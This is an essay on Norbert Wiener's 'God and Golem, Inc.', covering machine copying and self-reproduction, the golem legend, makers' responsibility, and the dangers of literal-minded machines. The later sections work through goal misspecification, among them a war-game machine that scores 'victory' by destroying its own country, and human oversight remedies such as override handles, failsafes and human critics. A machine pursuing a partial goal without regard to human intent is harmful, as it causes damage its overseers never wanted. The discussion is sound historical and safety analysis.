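Dennis Gabor of Imperial College, London, whose methods Wiener considered essentially similar to his own, built a smaller system that worked. Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock (1961), in *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself*, described an analog computer with 18 inputs, 94 adjustable terms and 80 multipliers. With 18 inputs there are 190 possible terms up to degree 2 alone, so the machine could use only a selection. It computed its terms in about two thousandths of a second. To train it, the operators repeatedly played a long record into it, and after each run the training device adjusted one coefficient so that the error never rose. If they supplied the input of an unknown mechanism and set that mechanism's output as the target, the machine became a model of the mechanism.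 Gabor's multiplier had an error of 0.5 percent or less at more than a thousand multiplications per second, but Wiener was still waiting to hear how accurate it was when he wrote the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*.

Engineers kept Wiener's basic idea and found other ways to make the measurements. An MIT report, *Measurement of the Kernels of a Nonlinear System by Crosscorrelation*, obtained the terms of his expansion by correlating a system's output with its white-noise input. According to WordDisk's *Wiener series*, the expansion is now named after him and is important for identifying nonlinear systems from their behavior.

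### Machines that the method cannot copy

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that his standard devices could approximate all machines. In *Cybernetics*, he said more carefully that the class he was discussing was very general but did not include every machine. Bose specified the most important restriction, which is that an input's influence on the output has to fade over time, because the Laguerre functions fade too. This excludes a switch that stays on permanently after a single pulse, and a learning machine whose early games never lose their influence on its play. Wiener discussed machines that learn and machines that reproduce as two halves of one subject, but his copying method does not work for every machine that learns.

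For machines in this class, the engineer can make a copy without having a description of the original or opening it. The copy also has a simple form, which Bose considered one of the theory's main contributions. No matter how the original mixes memory with nonlinear behavior, an engineer can replace it with a linear network with memory, followed by a nonlinear circuit without memory.

### Sending a person by telegraph

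The dial settings are a list of numbers, so an engineer could send them along a wire and set up a matching bank at the other end. Wiener wrote that a machine can generate a message, and the message can generate another machine. He compared this to the old joke that a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg, and to the liver fluke, a parasite that lives in sheep at one stage of its life and in pond snails at another.

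This brought him back to an idea he had toyed with before, sending a human being over a telegraph line. The idea follows from his view of people, whom he called "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves" in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (quoted in Brain Pickings, 2018). He added that a pattern is a message. If that is right, transmitting the pattern transmits the person. In 1964 he admitted that the difficulties were far beyond his ingenuity and that the idea might remain impracticable for as long as the human race exists. He still thought it conceivable, and joked that he did not want to make the telephone company a new competitor to the struggling railroads. He thought the idea entirely realizable for fairly simple machines.

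The noise method does little to make copying a person more feasible. People act on things that happened to them decades ago, and a method that relies on fading memory would lose the influence of those events. Sending the pattern also leaves the original where it was, so the result would be two people with the same habits. Wiener's definition of an operative image requires only that the copy do what the original does, and leaves open whether the copy would be the same person.

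### How copying errors become heredity

Wiener wanted his machines to have the variation and inheritance that Darwin's theory requires. The copies vary because copying is inaccurate, since no average is exact and no component is perfect. They pass on their variations because each copy serves as the original for the next.

For example, if an engineer copies the squaring machine by averaging ten thousand independent readings, the dial that should stand at √2, or about 1.414, will typically be off by about 0.06. Suppose it ends up at 1.47 and the other dials are correct. The copy then outputs roughly 1.04*u*² − 0.04. An engineer who copies this copy will be aiming at 1.47, so the second copy inherits the error and adds a new one, and nothing brings later copies back towards the first machine.

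Wiener also noticed that the first copy does what the black box does but, because it is built from white boxes, need not have the same internal structure. When one bank of white boxes serves as the model for another, the copy has the same structure and function.

Darwin's theory also requires selection, which Wiener's scheme does not supply. Every copy has the same chance of becoming an original unless somebody adds a test that favors some copies, like the criterion that a learning machine uses. The variation is also narrow, because errors can move the dials but cannot add a new kind of white box to the bank. All the descendants of a machine therefore stay within the range of behavior that the first bank could produce.

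### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented these ideas to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that the likeness to life was purely superficial. They argued that machines consist of iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure has nothing to do with how they work, whereas living matter is alive down to its molecules. Biochemists also knew that living matter multiplies when the two strands of DNA separate and each acts as a template that gathers the pieces of a new partner.

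Wiener agreed that the details differed. He replied that the fine structure of newer solid-state devices might matter too, that living things are probably not alive below the level of molecules, and that Gabor's less rigid method might be closer to biological reproduction than his own. His main argument was that rejecting an analogy without showing that it is unimportant is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener called the two processes "philosophically very similar" because in both an existing structure draws uncommitted material into its own pattern.

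This is a good defense of making the comparison, but it does not show that the comparison explains anything about living things. Wiener's own attempt to apply it to biology went wrong. He pointed out that a template is static, so some force or process has to bring the loose molecules together, and he suggested radiation. A molecule's identity might lie in the frequencies it emits, perhaps in the infrared, and these might encourage similar molecules to form nearby. He compared this to the way generators on a shared power network pull one another to the same frequency. To test the idea, he proposed finding which frequencies a large quantity of virus, such as crystals of tobacco mosaic virus, absorbs and emits, then shining light of those frequencies on virus in a nutrient to see whether it affects the production of more virus.

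Wiener called the suggestion tentative, and biologists have since explained the process without it. Random motion brings the building blocks to the DNA strand, and the ones that fit pair up with it through weak chemical bonds. Enzymes join them into a new strand. Wiener was right that a template cannot do the copying alone, but it needs enzymes rather than the radiation he suggested.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

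A more serious problem is that the circuit in Wiener's scheme plays no active part in its own reproduction, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first designs for self-reproducing machines, argues. Additional circuitry does the copying. Somebody has to supply a blank bank of white boxes for every new generation, along with the multipliers, the averaging circuits and the noise generator. The scheme cannot produce this equipment. A noise generator, for instance, is not a transducer in Wiener's sense, because no input determines its output.

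Wiener could have answered that a gene also needs help to copy itself, from the enzymes around it. But genes carry the instructions for making those enzymes, so a living cell produces its own copying equipment, whereas Wiener's white boxes carry no instructions for making white boxes.

John von Neumann had designed a machine that does make its own equipment. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that von Neumann had shown that a machine can have enough parts and a complicated enough structure to reproduce itself, while Wiener was looking for a working procedure. Von Neumann's general design, which he had proposed by 1948, has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape of coded instructions. The building unit reads the tape and assembles whatever machine it describes from simpler parts. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The control unit coordinates the other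 two. If the tape describes all three units, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape.

The tape has to serve as both instructions and something to copy. Otherwise it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on without end. The arrangement also allows evolution, because a change in the tape alters the machine that the building unit makes, and the copying unit passes the change on to later generations. Von Neumann showed that this could let offspring perform more complex tasks than their parents, which a fixed bank of white boxes does not allow.

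Von Neumann's design had gaps too. Before he died in 1957, he worked out the details only for an imaginary machine on a grid, where it would have filled about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. He ignored fuel and energy, and his machine could not repair itself. He also took its basic parts for granted, as any such theory must, but he warned that a theorist who makes them too large and too capable will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". By that standard, Wiener left out most of the problem, because he started with a finished bank of devices whose dials only needed setting.

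Von Neumann's and Wiener's designs can both do more than copying one machine requires. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a critic who considers a constructor that can build any machine absurdly more than self-replication needs. Wiener's bank likewise has to be able to imitate every machine in its class, even to copy just one. But Wiener's method can copy a machine that nobody understands, whereas von Neumann's building unit needs a full description of whatever it builds.

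### Machines and the image of God

Wiener included this engineering in a book about religion because of the biblical statement that God made man in His own image. People have children in their own image, and Wiener wrote that this seems to be either the echo or the prototype of God's act. He thought that people's wish to glorify God above man and man above matter led them to assume that machines could not do the same. The assumption supported sharp distinctions between the living and the nonliving and between creator and creature.

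Wiener argued that if machines can reproduce, then God's creation of man, the begetting of living things and the copying of machines may all belong to the same order of phenomena. He expected this idea to upset people even more than Darwin had, since it is a greater insult to be compared to a machine than to an ape. He remarked that such work would once have counted as sorcery. But he told readers not to take his method too seriously as a model of biological reproduction, and still less as a complete model of divine creation.

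The comparison fits parents and children much better than it fits God and man. An operative image can take over the work of its original, as children can eventually take over from their parents, but no orthodox Jew or Christian believes that human beings can take over from God. The image in Genesis must therefore be a partial likeness, and Wiener never said which of God's functions human beings reproduce. His method still gives a reason to doubt that only a living being or a god can make something in its own image, because a black box can pass its pattern of action to another device, provided a human engineer has built that device to receive it.

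## Where the golem appears in Wiener, and what makers answer for

The golem first appears in *God and Golem, Inc.* on page 49, at the start of Chapter V, where Wiener discusses the charge of sorcery. Two hundred years earlier, he writes, the Inquisition would have condemned any scholar who claimed to make machines that learn games or reproduce, unless he could convince some great patron that he could turn base metals into gold. Wiener's example is Rabbi Loew, who, he says, claimed that his incantations breathed life into a golem of clay, and who persuaded Emperor Rudolf. The other mention is in the closing paragraph, on page 95, where Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague".

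Apart from the title, Wiener doesn't mention the golem anywhere else. He doesn't describe it chopping wood, fetching water, growing, running wild on a Sabbath eve or being turned back into clay. When he writes about magic servants that get out of hand, he uses other stories, such as *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and "The Monkey's Paw". He also treats the late legend about Rabbi Loew as history.

On page 50, Wiener presents Rabbi Loew as a maker with a powerful patron, and his interest is in the patron. He adds that even in his own day, an inventor whose magic was useful to a computing-machine company could cast black spells until doomsday without the least personal risk. He is being sarcastic about people who object to sorcery until it looks profitable.

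### The golem in *Cybernetics* and in the title

Wiener had written about the golem before, and less kindly, in chapter I of *Cybernetics*. There he listed the automata that people of each age had made or imagined with the technology they had. In Newton's time they made clockwork music boxes with little figures turning stiffly on top. In the nineteenth century they thought of the automaton as a heat engine, and the automata of the 1940s opened doors with photocells and aimed guns by radar. His example from the days of magic was the golem, a "bizarre and sinister" concept of a clay figure that the rabbi brought to life by blasphemously using the name of God. He judged that neither the Greek nor the magical automaton lay on the main line of development toward the modern machine, and that neither had much influence on serious philosophy, whereas clockwork had mattered a great deal to Descartes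 and Leibniz.

In 1948 Wiener placed the golem off the main line of the machine's ancestry, but by 1964 he treated it as the machine's counterpart. These judgments are compatible, since a golem can resemble a computer without being its ancestor. In 1948 he expressed his own horror of the golem, but in 1964 he attributed the horror of sorcery to other people and asked whether it was justified. He seems not to have used the golem in between. The index to the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* lists Faust, Peter Pan and Santa Claus, but not the golem.

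In the last paragraph of *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener also explains the title. He had insisted on discussing creative activity under one heading instead of dividing it among God, man and the machine, so he thought the title took no more than an author's normal liberty. He introduced the comparison between machine and golem with the words "as I have already said", although he had not said it earlier in the book. The closest he had come was the list of automata in *Cybernetics*. He did not explain the "Inc." It may only mean that God, man and machine are grouped under one name, like a company, but after the remark about the computing-machine company it also brings business to mind.

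The blurb for Penguin Random House's *God & Golem, Inc* (1966) gives the golem a bigger part than Wiener's text does. It includes the question of whether God is to golem as man is to machines, and describes the golem of Jewish legend as an embryonic Adam, shapeless and not fully created, "hence a monster". Neither the analogy nor the monster is in Wiener's text. The analogy has some support in the rabbinic use of the word golem for Adam, whom God made. But Wiener mentions the golem of Prague, so in his comparison the rabbi is to the golem as the engineer is to the machine. The change of maker matters because a rabbi, unlike God, may have to answer to other people for what he makes.

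### Sorcery and simony

To explain why sorcery counts as a sin, Wiener turned to the Black Mass, the sorcerer's misuse of the Christian rite. For an unbeliever it is a meaningless if obscene ceremony. Wiener argued that those who take part in it are much nearer to orthodoxy than most people realize, because the sorcerer and the believer agree on four things:

1. In the Mass the priest performs a real miracle, and the Host, the consecrated bread, becomes the body of Christ.
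2. The Host can then perform further miracles.
3. Only a duly ordained priest can consecrate it.
4. A priest never loses this power, although one whom the Church has unfrocked uses it at the peril of damnation.

Anyone who accepts all this might try to get hold of the Host and use its power for personal advantage. Wiener considers this, rather than the orgies, the central sin of the Black Mass. In his account, the magic of the Host is good in itself, and the sorcerer sins by diverting it from its proper purpose, the glory of God.

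Wiener's other example is Simon Magus, a magician in the New Testament who tried to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter. Simony, the buying and selling of Church offices and the powers that go with them, is named after him. Wiener imagined how puzzled and aggrieved Simon must have been to learn that the powers were not for sale. He wrote that inventors meet the same attitude when they refuse a flattering offer from an industrialist. He recalled that Dante put notorious simonists of his time at the bottom of Hell, and remarked that in the rational world of today the sin is of course extinct. He then wrote "It is extinct" three times, first with an exclamation mark, then with a full stop, then with a question mark.

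For Wiener, the modern form of the sin is using the magic of automation for personal profit or to let loose a nuclear war. He proposed to call it simony or sorcery, without choosing between them, although a sorcerer misuses a power, while a simonist treats it as merchandise and might even use it well afterwards. Wiener treated both as the use of great powers for base purposes. This description fits nuclear war better than profit, since almost everyone who builds or buys a machine hopes to gain something by it, and Wiener can hardly have meant to condemn them all. The believer and the sorcerer can both recognize abuse of the Host because they know what it is for, but nobody has defined the purpose of a computer in the same way. Wiener ruled out "vain or selfish purposes" but gave no test for telling them from ordinary ones.

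Wiener did not think his argument required faith. He wrote that not everything is permitted to people, whether or not they believe in God, and that as long as they keep one trace of ethical discrimination, using great powers for base purposes will be the full moral equivalent of sorcery. The religious comparison was still useful to him because it showed how a power can be good while some uses of it are sinful. This allowed him to defend research on automata and condemn some of the people who wanted the results.

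Wiener thought it legitimate to study how to make automata for as long as anyone can make them, whether in metal or only in principle, and he thought fixed limits on curiosity stultify human intelligence. He objected to certain motives for automation that go beyond curiosity, but he did not admire curiosity without a purpose either. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he told of a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player piano and, within a week or two, cared only about the mechanism, not the music. Wiener thought this attitude would be admirable in a second-year high-school student. He believed Americans had plenty of know-how but too little "know-what", the ability to determine what their purposes should be.

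### The gadget worshiper

Wiener most distrusted the motives of the gadget worshiper, a type of engineer or organizer of engineering. He knew the type from his own world of free enterprise and the profit motive, but wrote that it exists under communism as well. In his account, gadget worshipers want power and are impatient with people for being undependable and unpredictable. Such a man can be recognized by his subordinates, who are meek and hard-working and usually become ineffective once they stop working under his direction. He is delighted to learn that a fast, dependable machine can take over some of their functions and obey without argument. Wiener compared the machine to the artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and to the Slave of the Lamp, who wants neither a weekly day off nor a television set. He also thought it morally convenient for the master, because it will not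 question plans that are close to the edge of what is right.

A human subordinate who hesitates gives the master a chance to think again. This check is already weak in Wiener's account, because the gadget worshiper picks people who are unlikely to object. But even a meek assistant may one day refuse an order, unlike the machines Wiener describes here.

Wiener suspected a further motive, the desire to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision. A person can shift the blame to chance, to superiors whose policies nobody may question, or to a device that he doesn't fully understand but presumes to be objective. Wiener gave five examples. In all of them, somebody still makes a decision:

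| Wiener's example | Where the blame goes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shipwrecked castaways draw lots for whom they will eat first | Chance | To eat one another |
| Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Nazi murder of the Jews, defends himself at his trial | His superiors | To carry out their policy |
| An officer gives a firing squad some blank cartridges among the live ones | Whichever men had live rounds | To fire |
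| An official pushes the button in the next atomic war | Superiors or a device | To push it |
| Someone vows to sacrifice the first living creature he sees after a safe return | Chance and the vow | To make the vow |

Drawing lots is less bad than the firing squad, because every castaway has the same chance and nobody pretends that the death is an accident. The firing squad is closer to self-deception. If six men fire and one of them has a blank, each can tell himself that his own shot may have been harmless, although the chance of that is only one in six and five bullets have hit the prisoner.

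Wiener conceded that the motive of escaping blame is hard to establish in any concrete case, and he named no engineer who had built a machine for that reason. His examples show that people do try to shift responsibility, but only the atomic button involves advanced machinery, and that example is a prediction. Even so, a machine makes a tempting excuse, because it looks more impartial than a commander and more reasonable than a lottery. It is also a worse excuse than the castaways had, because somebody chose the machine's goal, whereas nobody chooses how a fair lot falls.

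### The missile letter of 1947

Wiener had refused to hand over a dangerous power long before he wrote about Simon Magus. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that his wartime anti-aircraft work had led to a prototype for an automatic gun. After the war, a research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft corporation asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime government body. Wiener (1947) refused in a reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published that January.

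By custom, scholars gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist had to reconsider this custom, because providing information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. In his view, guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home. He argued that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited powers to the people they least trusted. He would therefore take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas, and he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

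Wiener knew he was censoring himself, but he objected to censorship by others. Wartime secrecy had stopped scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking freely. If this continued in peacetime, he wrote, it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist". A scientist who knows only his own part of a weapon is much like a man in a firing squad who doesn't know whether his cartridge is live.

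Wiener admitted that his refusal would not keep the paper from the missile builders, because the government owned it and they could get it elsewhere with enough effort. He called his protest a matter of form and welcomed the chance to raise the moral issue. He also sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

In *Pure Science*, published that April in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honorable but "utopian". He pointed out that nobody can tell which discoveries will later have military uses, so a scientist who suppresses some information ought to suppress all of it. This would be a serious problem for a general rule, but Wiener was answering one man, who had told him what the paper would be used for. Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose missiles and condone the bombing of whole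 areas in "normal" warfare. Wiener had not condoned such bombing in the letter, and he had given the bombing of two cities as his reason for changing his mind.

Fenwick raised a stronger objection to how blame was assigned, noting that scientists, Albert Einstein among them, had drawn the military's attention to nuclear fission and pushed through the atomic program. The generals had not perverted an innocent discovery. This counts against Wiener's picture of scientists who hand their powers to people they distrust, but it supports his conclusion that the makers share the responsibility. Fenwick put little hope in individual consciences because research had become collective and depended on money from big business and the government. He believed that only socialism could change what scientists worked on.

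Wiener's refusal to share knowledge in the letter is consistent with his defense of unlimited curiosity in the 1964 book if he meant that a scientist may study anything but need not supply the results to everyone. In the book's terms, he refused the aircraft company as Saint Peter refused Simon Magus, although Peter still had his powers to withhold, while Wiener's paper was already government property.

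Wiener also thought he should warn the people whom automation would affect. In Wiener (1949), *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he introduced himself to the head of the American auto workers' union as a mathematician with a long-standing interest in automatic machinery. He had tried repeatedly to get in touch because he considered the machinery's social consequences so great. Automation endangered manufacturing workers, who would have no say in what the engineers built unless somebody told them about it in time.

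### Builder, buyer and user

Wiener did not work out how to divide responsibility among builders, buyers and users. In the missile letter, he held builders responsible for what they hand over. His other examples include two buyers, Simon Magus and the captain of industry, and one user, the official at the atomic button. The gadget worshiper may build machines or only organize the people who do.

Wiener was clear that the machine cannot be blamed. In *Robot Makes Free*, Nemenyi (2023) notes that Wiener preferred the word "automatic" to "autonomous" and never approvingly described machines as autonomous. An automatic machine moves by itself but cannot choose its own ends. In a talk before a student performance of *R.U.R.* in May 1950, Wiener imagined an aircraft factory with two dozen assembly-line robots and one human "taping expert" to tell them what to do. Nemenyi concludes that the engineer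 governs the machines.

This is straightforward if the machine only carries out instructions. A learning machine is a harder case, because it can acquire habits that its programmer did not foresee, as Samuel's checkers program did. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener accepted that such a machine need not make the decisions people would have made, or even decisions they would find acceptable. He still wrote that someone who throws his responsibility on the machine, "whether it can learn or not", will find it coming back to him on the whirlwind. On this view, a person who lets a machine decide cannot excuse himself by saying its decision surprised him, because he chose to let it decide. That puts a heavy burden on the user, and also on the builder if he knows what the user intends.

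In the same book Wiener described bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood. A person whom an organization uses as a cog, he wrote, "is in fact an element in the machine". This makes it less clear how such a person can be responsible for anything, although Wiener plainly did not mean to excuse Eichmann. The golem legend doesn't help much with this problem. Rabbi Loew makes the golem, owns it, gives it orders and knows how to stop it, so nobody has to ask which of these makes him responsible. A guided missile involves a mathematician, a manufacturer, an air force and an official who gives the order, and each can blame the other three.

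In simony, the seller and the buyer both sin, and neither is less guilty because the other took part. If misusing automation is a sin of this kind, sharing responsibility does not reduce it, and the mathematician and the official can each answer fully for their own act. Wiener's argument does not need the religious vocabulary, since a reader with no religion can hold the same view without the word sin, but the vocabulary is a quick way to reject the excuse that somebody else was also to blame.

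New powers can also make people responsible for things that nobody used to decide. Wiener described a dinner at which a group of doctors, including a Nobel laureate, discussed whether medicine might one day postpone death indefinitely. He found the idea terrifying, above all for the doctors. Humanity could not survive if everyone lived indefinitely, so almost every death would follow from somebody's decision, and patients might come to see their doctor as their eventual executioner. People facing such decisions would have a strong reason to want a machine to take the blame.

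Wiener rejected both the attitude of the gadget worshiper and that of the man who sees only blasphemy in mechanical aids to thought. Braiterman, in *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, reads him as wanting to preserve the human element in systems that combine people and machines, partly because the brain can handle vague ideas that a computer of the time could not. For translation, Wiener suggested that a machine could offer many possible versions of a sentence and leave an expert "the highly responsible task" of choosing among them. The expert could handle more text than before and would still answer for the result. Wiener thought this applied at least as strongly to medicine. A diagnostic machine might pick out things for a doctor to consider, but if it regularly completed the diagnosis without a doctor, he expected it sooner or later to cause much ill health and many deaths.

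## Literal obedience: Wiener's account of the danger, and Samuel's reply

Gadget worshipers admire machines for their obedience, but Wiener thought that obedience could be dangerous. In Chapter V of *God and Golem, Inc.*, he turns from the sin of sorcery to the risk that sorcerers run in this life. He takes his examples from an Arabian tale, a German poem and an English horror story. In all three, magic harms the people who use it, and none includes a golem.

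### The jinni, the broom and the monkey's paw

In "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Thousand Nights and a Night*, a fisherman pulls up a jar that bears the Seal of Solomon. He breaks the seal and lets out an enormous jinni, a spirit whom King Solomon had imprisoned for rebellion. The jinni had at first meant to reward anyone who freed him, but after ages in the jar he decided to kill the first mortal he met, especially the man who freed him. The fisherman plays on the jinni's vanity and gets him to show how he could fit into such a small jar. Then the fisherman puts the lid back on and throws the jar into the sea.

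The tale of the fisherman and the jinni fits Wiener's argument least well. The fisherman gives no order, so the jinni has nothing to take too literally. The danger is that he releases a power without knowing what it will do. He escapes only because the jinni is vain, a weakness a machine would not have.

Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* comes closer. A sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill the water butt. The lazy boy half remembers one of his master's spells and uses it to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works promptly and well, but nothing links it to the water level, so it keeps going when the butt overflows. The boy cannot recall the words that stop it, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home. Wiener had some sympathy for the apprentice, and called laziness the true mother of invention. He recalled the boy who tended one of Thomas Newcomen's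 early steam engines and tied the valve string to a moving part, so that the engine worked its own valve.

The broom does what the apprentice asked and keeps doing it after the order has served its purpose. The Prague golem would have been a weaker example of literal obedience, because in the Sabbath story it stops doing its chores and goes into a frenzy.

In "The Monkey's Paw", by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw. A holy man has given it the power to grant three wishes to each of three owners, to show that defying fate is foolish. The first owner's last wish was for death, and the sergeant-major, who was the second, will not talk about his own wishes. He is about to burn the paw when the father rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon a gentleman from the factory where the son works comes to tell the parents that their son has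 died in an accident. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. At the mother's suggestion they wish him back, and something knocks at the door in the dark. They use the third wish to send the ghost away.

The parents get exactly what they asked for, and learn the consequences when it is too late to withdraw the wish. Nobody comes home in time to put things right, as the sorcerer does in Goethe's poem. Wiener concluded that magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded. If it grants anything, it grants what a person asks for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". He expected automation to be literal-minded in the same way.

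Wiener had already used two of these tales in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is completely literal-minded, and a machine that learns to the jinni, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions people would have made or would accept. He also mentioned the fisherman who asks heaven for too many favors on his wife's behalf and ends up where he started. In his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he added the apprentice and treated all these tales as examples of literal-minded magic. By 1964 he expected literal-mindedness from learning machines in particular.

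The later view is an improvement, because a learning machine can pursue its goal literally and still be unpredictable in how it gets there. Samuel's checkers program changed its weights in ways he had not foreseen, yet always worked toward the goal he had given it. The 1954 division between the paw and the jinni hides this combination, which is more dangerous than either quality alone.

### How a wish goes wrong

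Wiener's argument in *God and Golem, Inc.* has five steps:

1. Somebody gives a machine a goal that expresses only part of what they want.
2. The machine chooses whatever best achieves that goal and gives no weight to anything else.
3. It works indirectly, so its early actions do not reveal how the wish will come true.
4. The result becomes clear only at the end.
5. Nobody compares the intermediate results with the original intention, so nobody turns back in time.

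People have always been able to ask for the wrong thing, but Wiener thought the mistake most serious when they pursue a goal indirectly and can't see the result until the end. People usually get what they want by feedback, comparing their progress with what they expected. Then, he wrote, "the feedback goes through us", and a person who sees things going wrong can stop. If all the feedback happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, a small mistake in the goal can grow into a catastrophe.

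The bottle factory example in his 1960 article shows how this could happen without magic. The factory is programmed to maximize productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gives no figures, but suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000. After 180 days the owner has 720,000 bottles he cannot sell. If he had counted his stock every 30 days, he could have stopped at 120,000. The goal is equally bad in both cases, but the monthly count limits the damage because it puts a person back into the feedback loop.

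The machine in this example keeps working and obeys its owner. In the article, Wiener treats the problem as one of communication between two agencies, foreign to each other, that are working toward a common purpose. If one has told the other only part of that purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. He writes that where people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

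This account applies to people as well as machines. A contractor who follows a bad contract to the letter can do similar harm. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener also applied the tales to human organizations, and wrote that a monkey's paw of skin and bone is as deadly as one of steel. But a human contractor may notice that the client cannot possibly want 720,000 spare bottles, and ask about the order. Wiener's machines lacked this general knowledge of what people want.

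### A war won on points

Wiener worried most about nuclear war. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had proposed a chess-playing machine and suggested that it might lead to one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Wiener warned his readers that Shannon meant this seriously.

A learning machine needs a record of past games, and nobody had a record of nuclear wars. In the 1960 article, Wiener pointed out that gathering enough real experience to program the machine would probably wipe out humanity. Military technique would also change so much in the meantime that the experience would be out of date. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write down what counts as winning. Wiener thought that such rules always lag behind the facts, and he repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before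 that.

If the rules do not ask for the survival of one's own side, the machine will not try to secure it. Wiener describes a machine that wins a nominal victory on points at the cost of everything its country cares about, including its existence. An invented game shows how that could come about. Each side has 100 cities, and the machine can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Enemy cities destroyed | Own cities destroyed | Score if only enemy losses count | Score if own losses count against it |
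|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-out attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Surprise attack | 90 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

If only enemy losses count, the machine chooses the all-out attack and both countries disappear. If its own country's losses are subtracted, it chooses the surprise attack, in which that country loses 80 cities, because enough enemy losses can still outweigh any number of its own. The machine holds fire only if the rules forbid any policy that destroys the country, whatever the policy scores. Wiener therefore wanted the definition of victory to explicitly include survival.

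In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had already distinguished between preferences, which are tendencies a machine can depart from, and constraints, which are features it cannot change. He warned that if a designer lets a chess machine learn without building in the rules of chess as constraints, it may change without notice into a machine that does a totally different task. In the war game, a penalty for lost cities works like a preference, while a ban on national destruction is a constraint.

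A constraint covers only the harm that its author has thought of. A ban on losing one's own cities does not cover hunger, disease or the ruin of neutral countries, and in 1964 people could only guess at these effects. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so Wiener said it had no experts. He also thought that the people most likely to write the rules had reasons to underestimate the damage. Those who predicted the least could present themselves as patriots. If such a war made no sense, generals and admirals would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once. Many people would therefore ask for victory and forget to rule out the harm that could come with it.

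Wiener had little evidence that anyone was building such a machine. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States, or both, were toying with the idea. But his argument is conditional and holds for any machine that learns to fight by playing a game with badly chosen rules.

### The handle, the failsafe and the human critic

One of Wiener's remedies is to let a person take over from the machine. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use when he found himself "driving smack into a tree". The handle restores the missing step, in which a person compares what is happening with what he wanted.

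An off switch helps only if the operator sees the danger in time, as a driver must see a tree in time to stop. In the 1960 article, Wiener explained this limit by comparing paralysis with ataxia. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand without signals about the body's position. An operator who doesn't know when to use the off switch has the same problem. Similarly, the correct spell in one of his master's books would have been little help to the apprentice if he had drowned before finding it.

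Wiener was also skeptical of failsafe design, then popular as a protection against accidental nuclear war. A failsafe device fails in a harmless way. For example, a pump that breaks down should empty itself rather than explode under pressure. Wiener considered the technique legitimate and possibly necessary, but not sufficient. He thought it was useful against a danger that the designer already understands, but had very little value against one that nobody has recognized. Dangers that could exterminate the human race "do not bear a label on their face", he wrote, and only a very careful study of society might reveal one before it arrives.

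Literal obedience raises a further difficulty, which Wiener did not spell out. A failsafe device responds to a malfunction, but the machine in the war game is working correctly when it orders the attack. A designer could add a separate check for bad outcomes, but would first have to specify which outcomes are bad, which is the same problem that made the machine dangerous.

Wiener's most developed remedy is the human critic, an expert who judges the machine's work while it is still going on. He introduced the idea for tasks whose measure of success involves people and is hard to reduce to rules. Translation was his main case, since the United States and Russia each had too few translators to keep up with what the other was saying. A translation is good if its readers get the same impression as readers of the original. Because that is hard to measure, Wiener suggested a substitute test. One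 machine translates an English text into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and someone who knows English checks whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original.

Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that copied every text unchanged would pass it without producing a word of Danish. He did not expect linguists to find a complete set of rules in the foreseeable future. He also pointed out that a small error can do great damage if a government bases its policy on the translation.

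He therefore wanted an expert translator to teach the machine by exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils, and to choose among the versions it offered. In time the machine might learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course, but the translation office would still have to employ a linguist whose judgment it could trust. He wanted doctors to play the same part in medical diagnosis. He also believed that people would have to keep revising their aims, because people in any one period are not wise enough to settle them for good.

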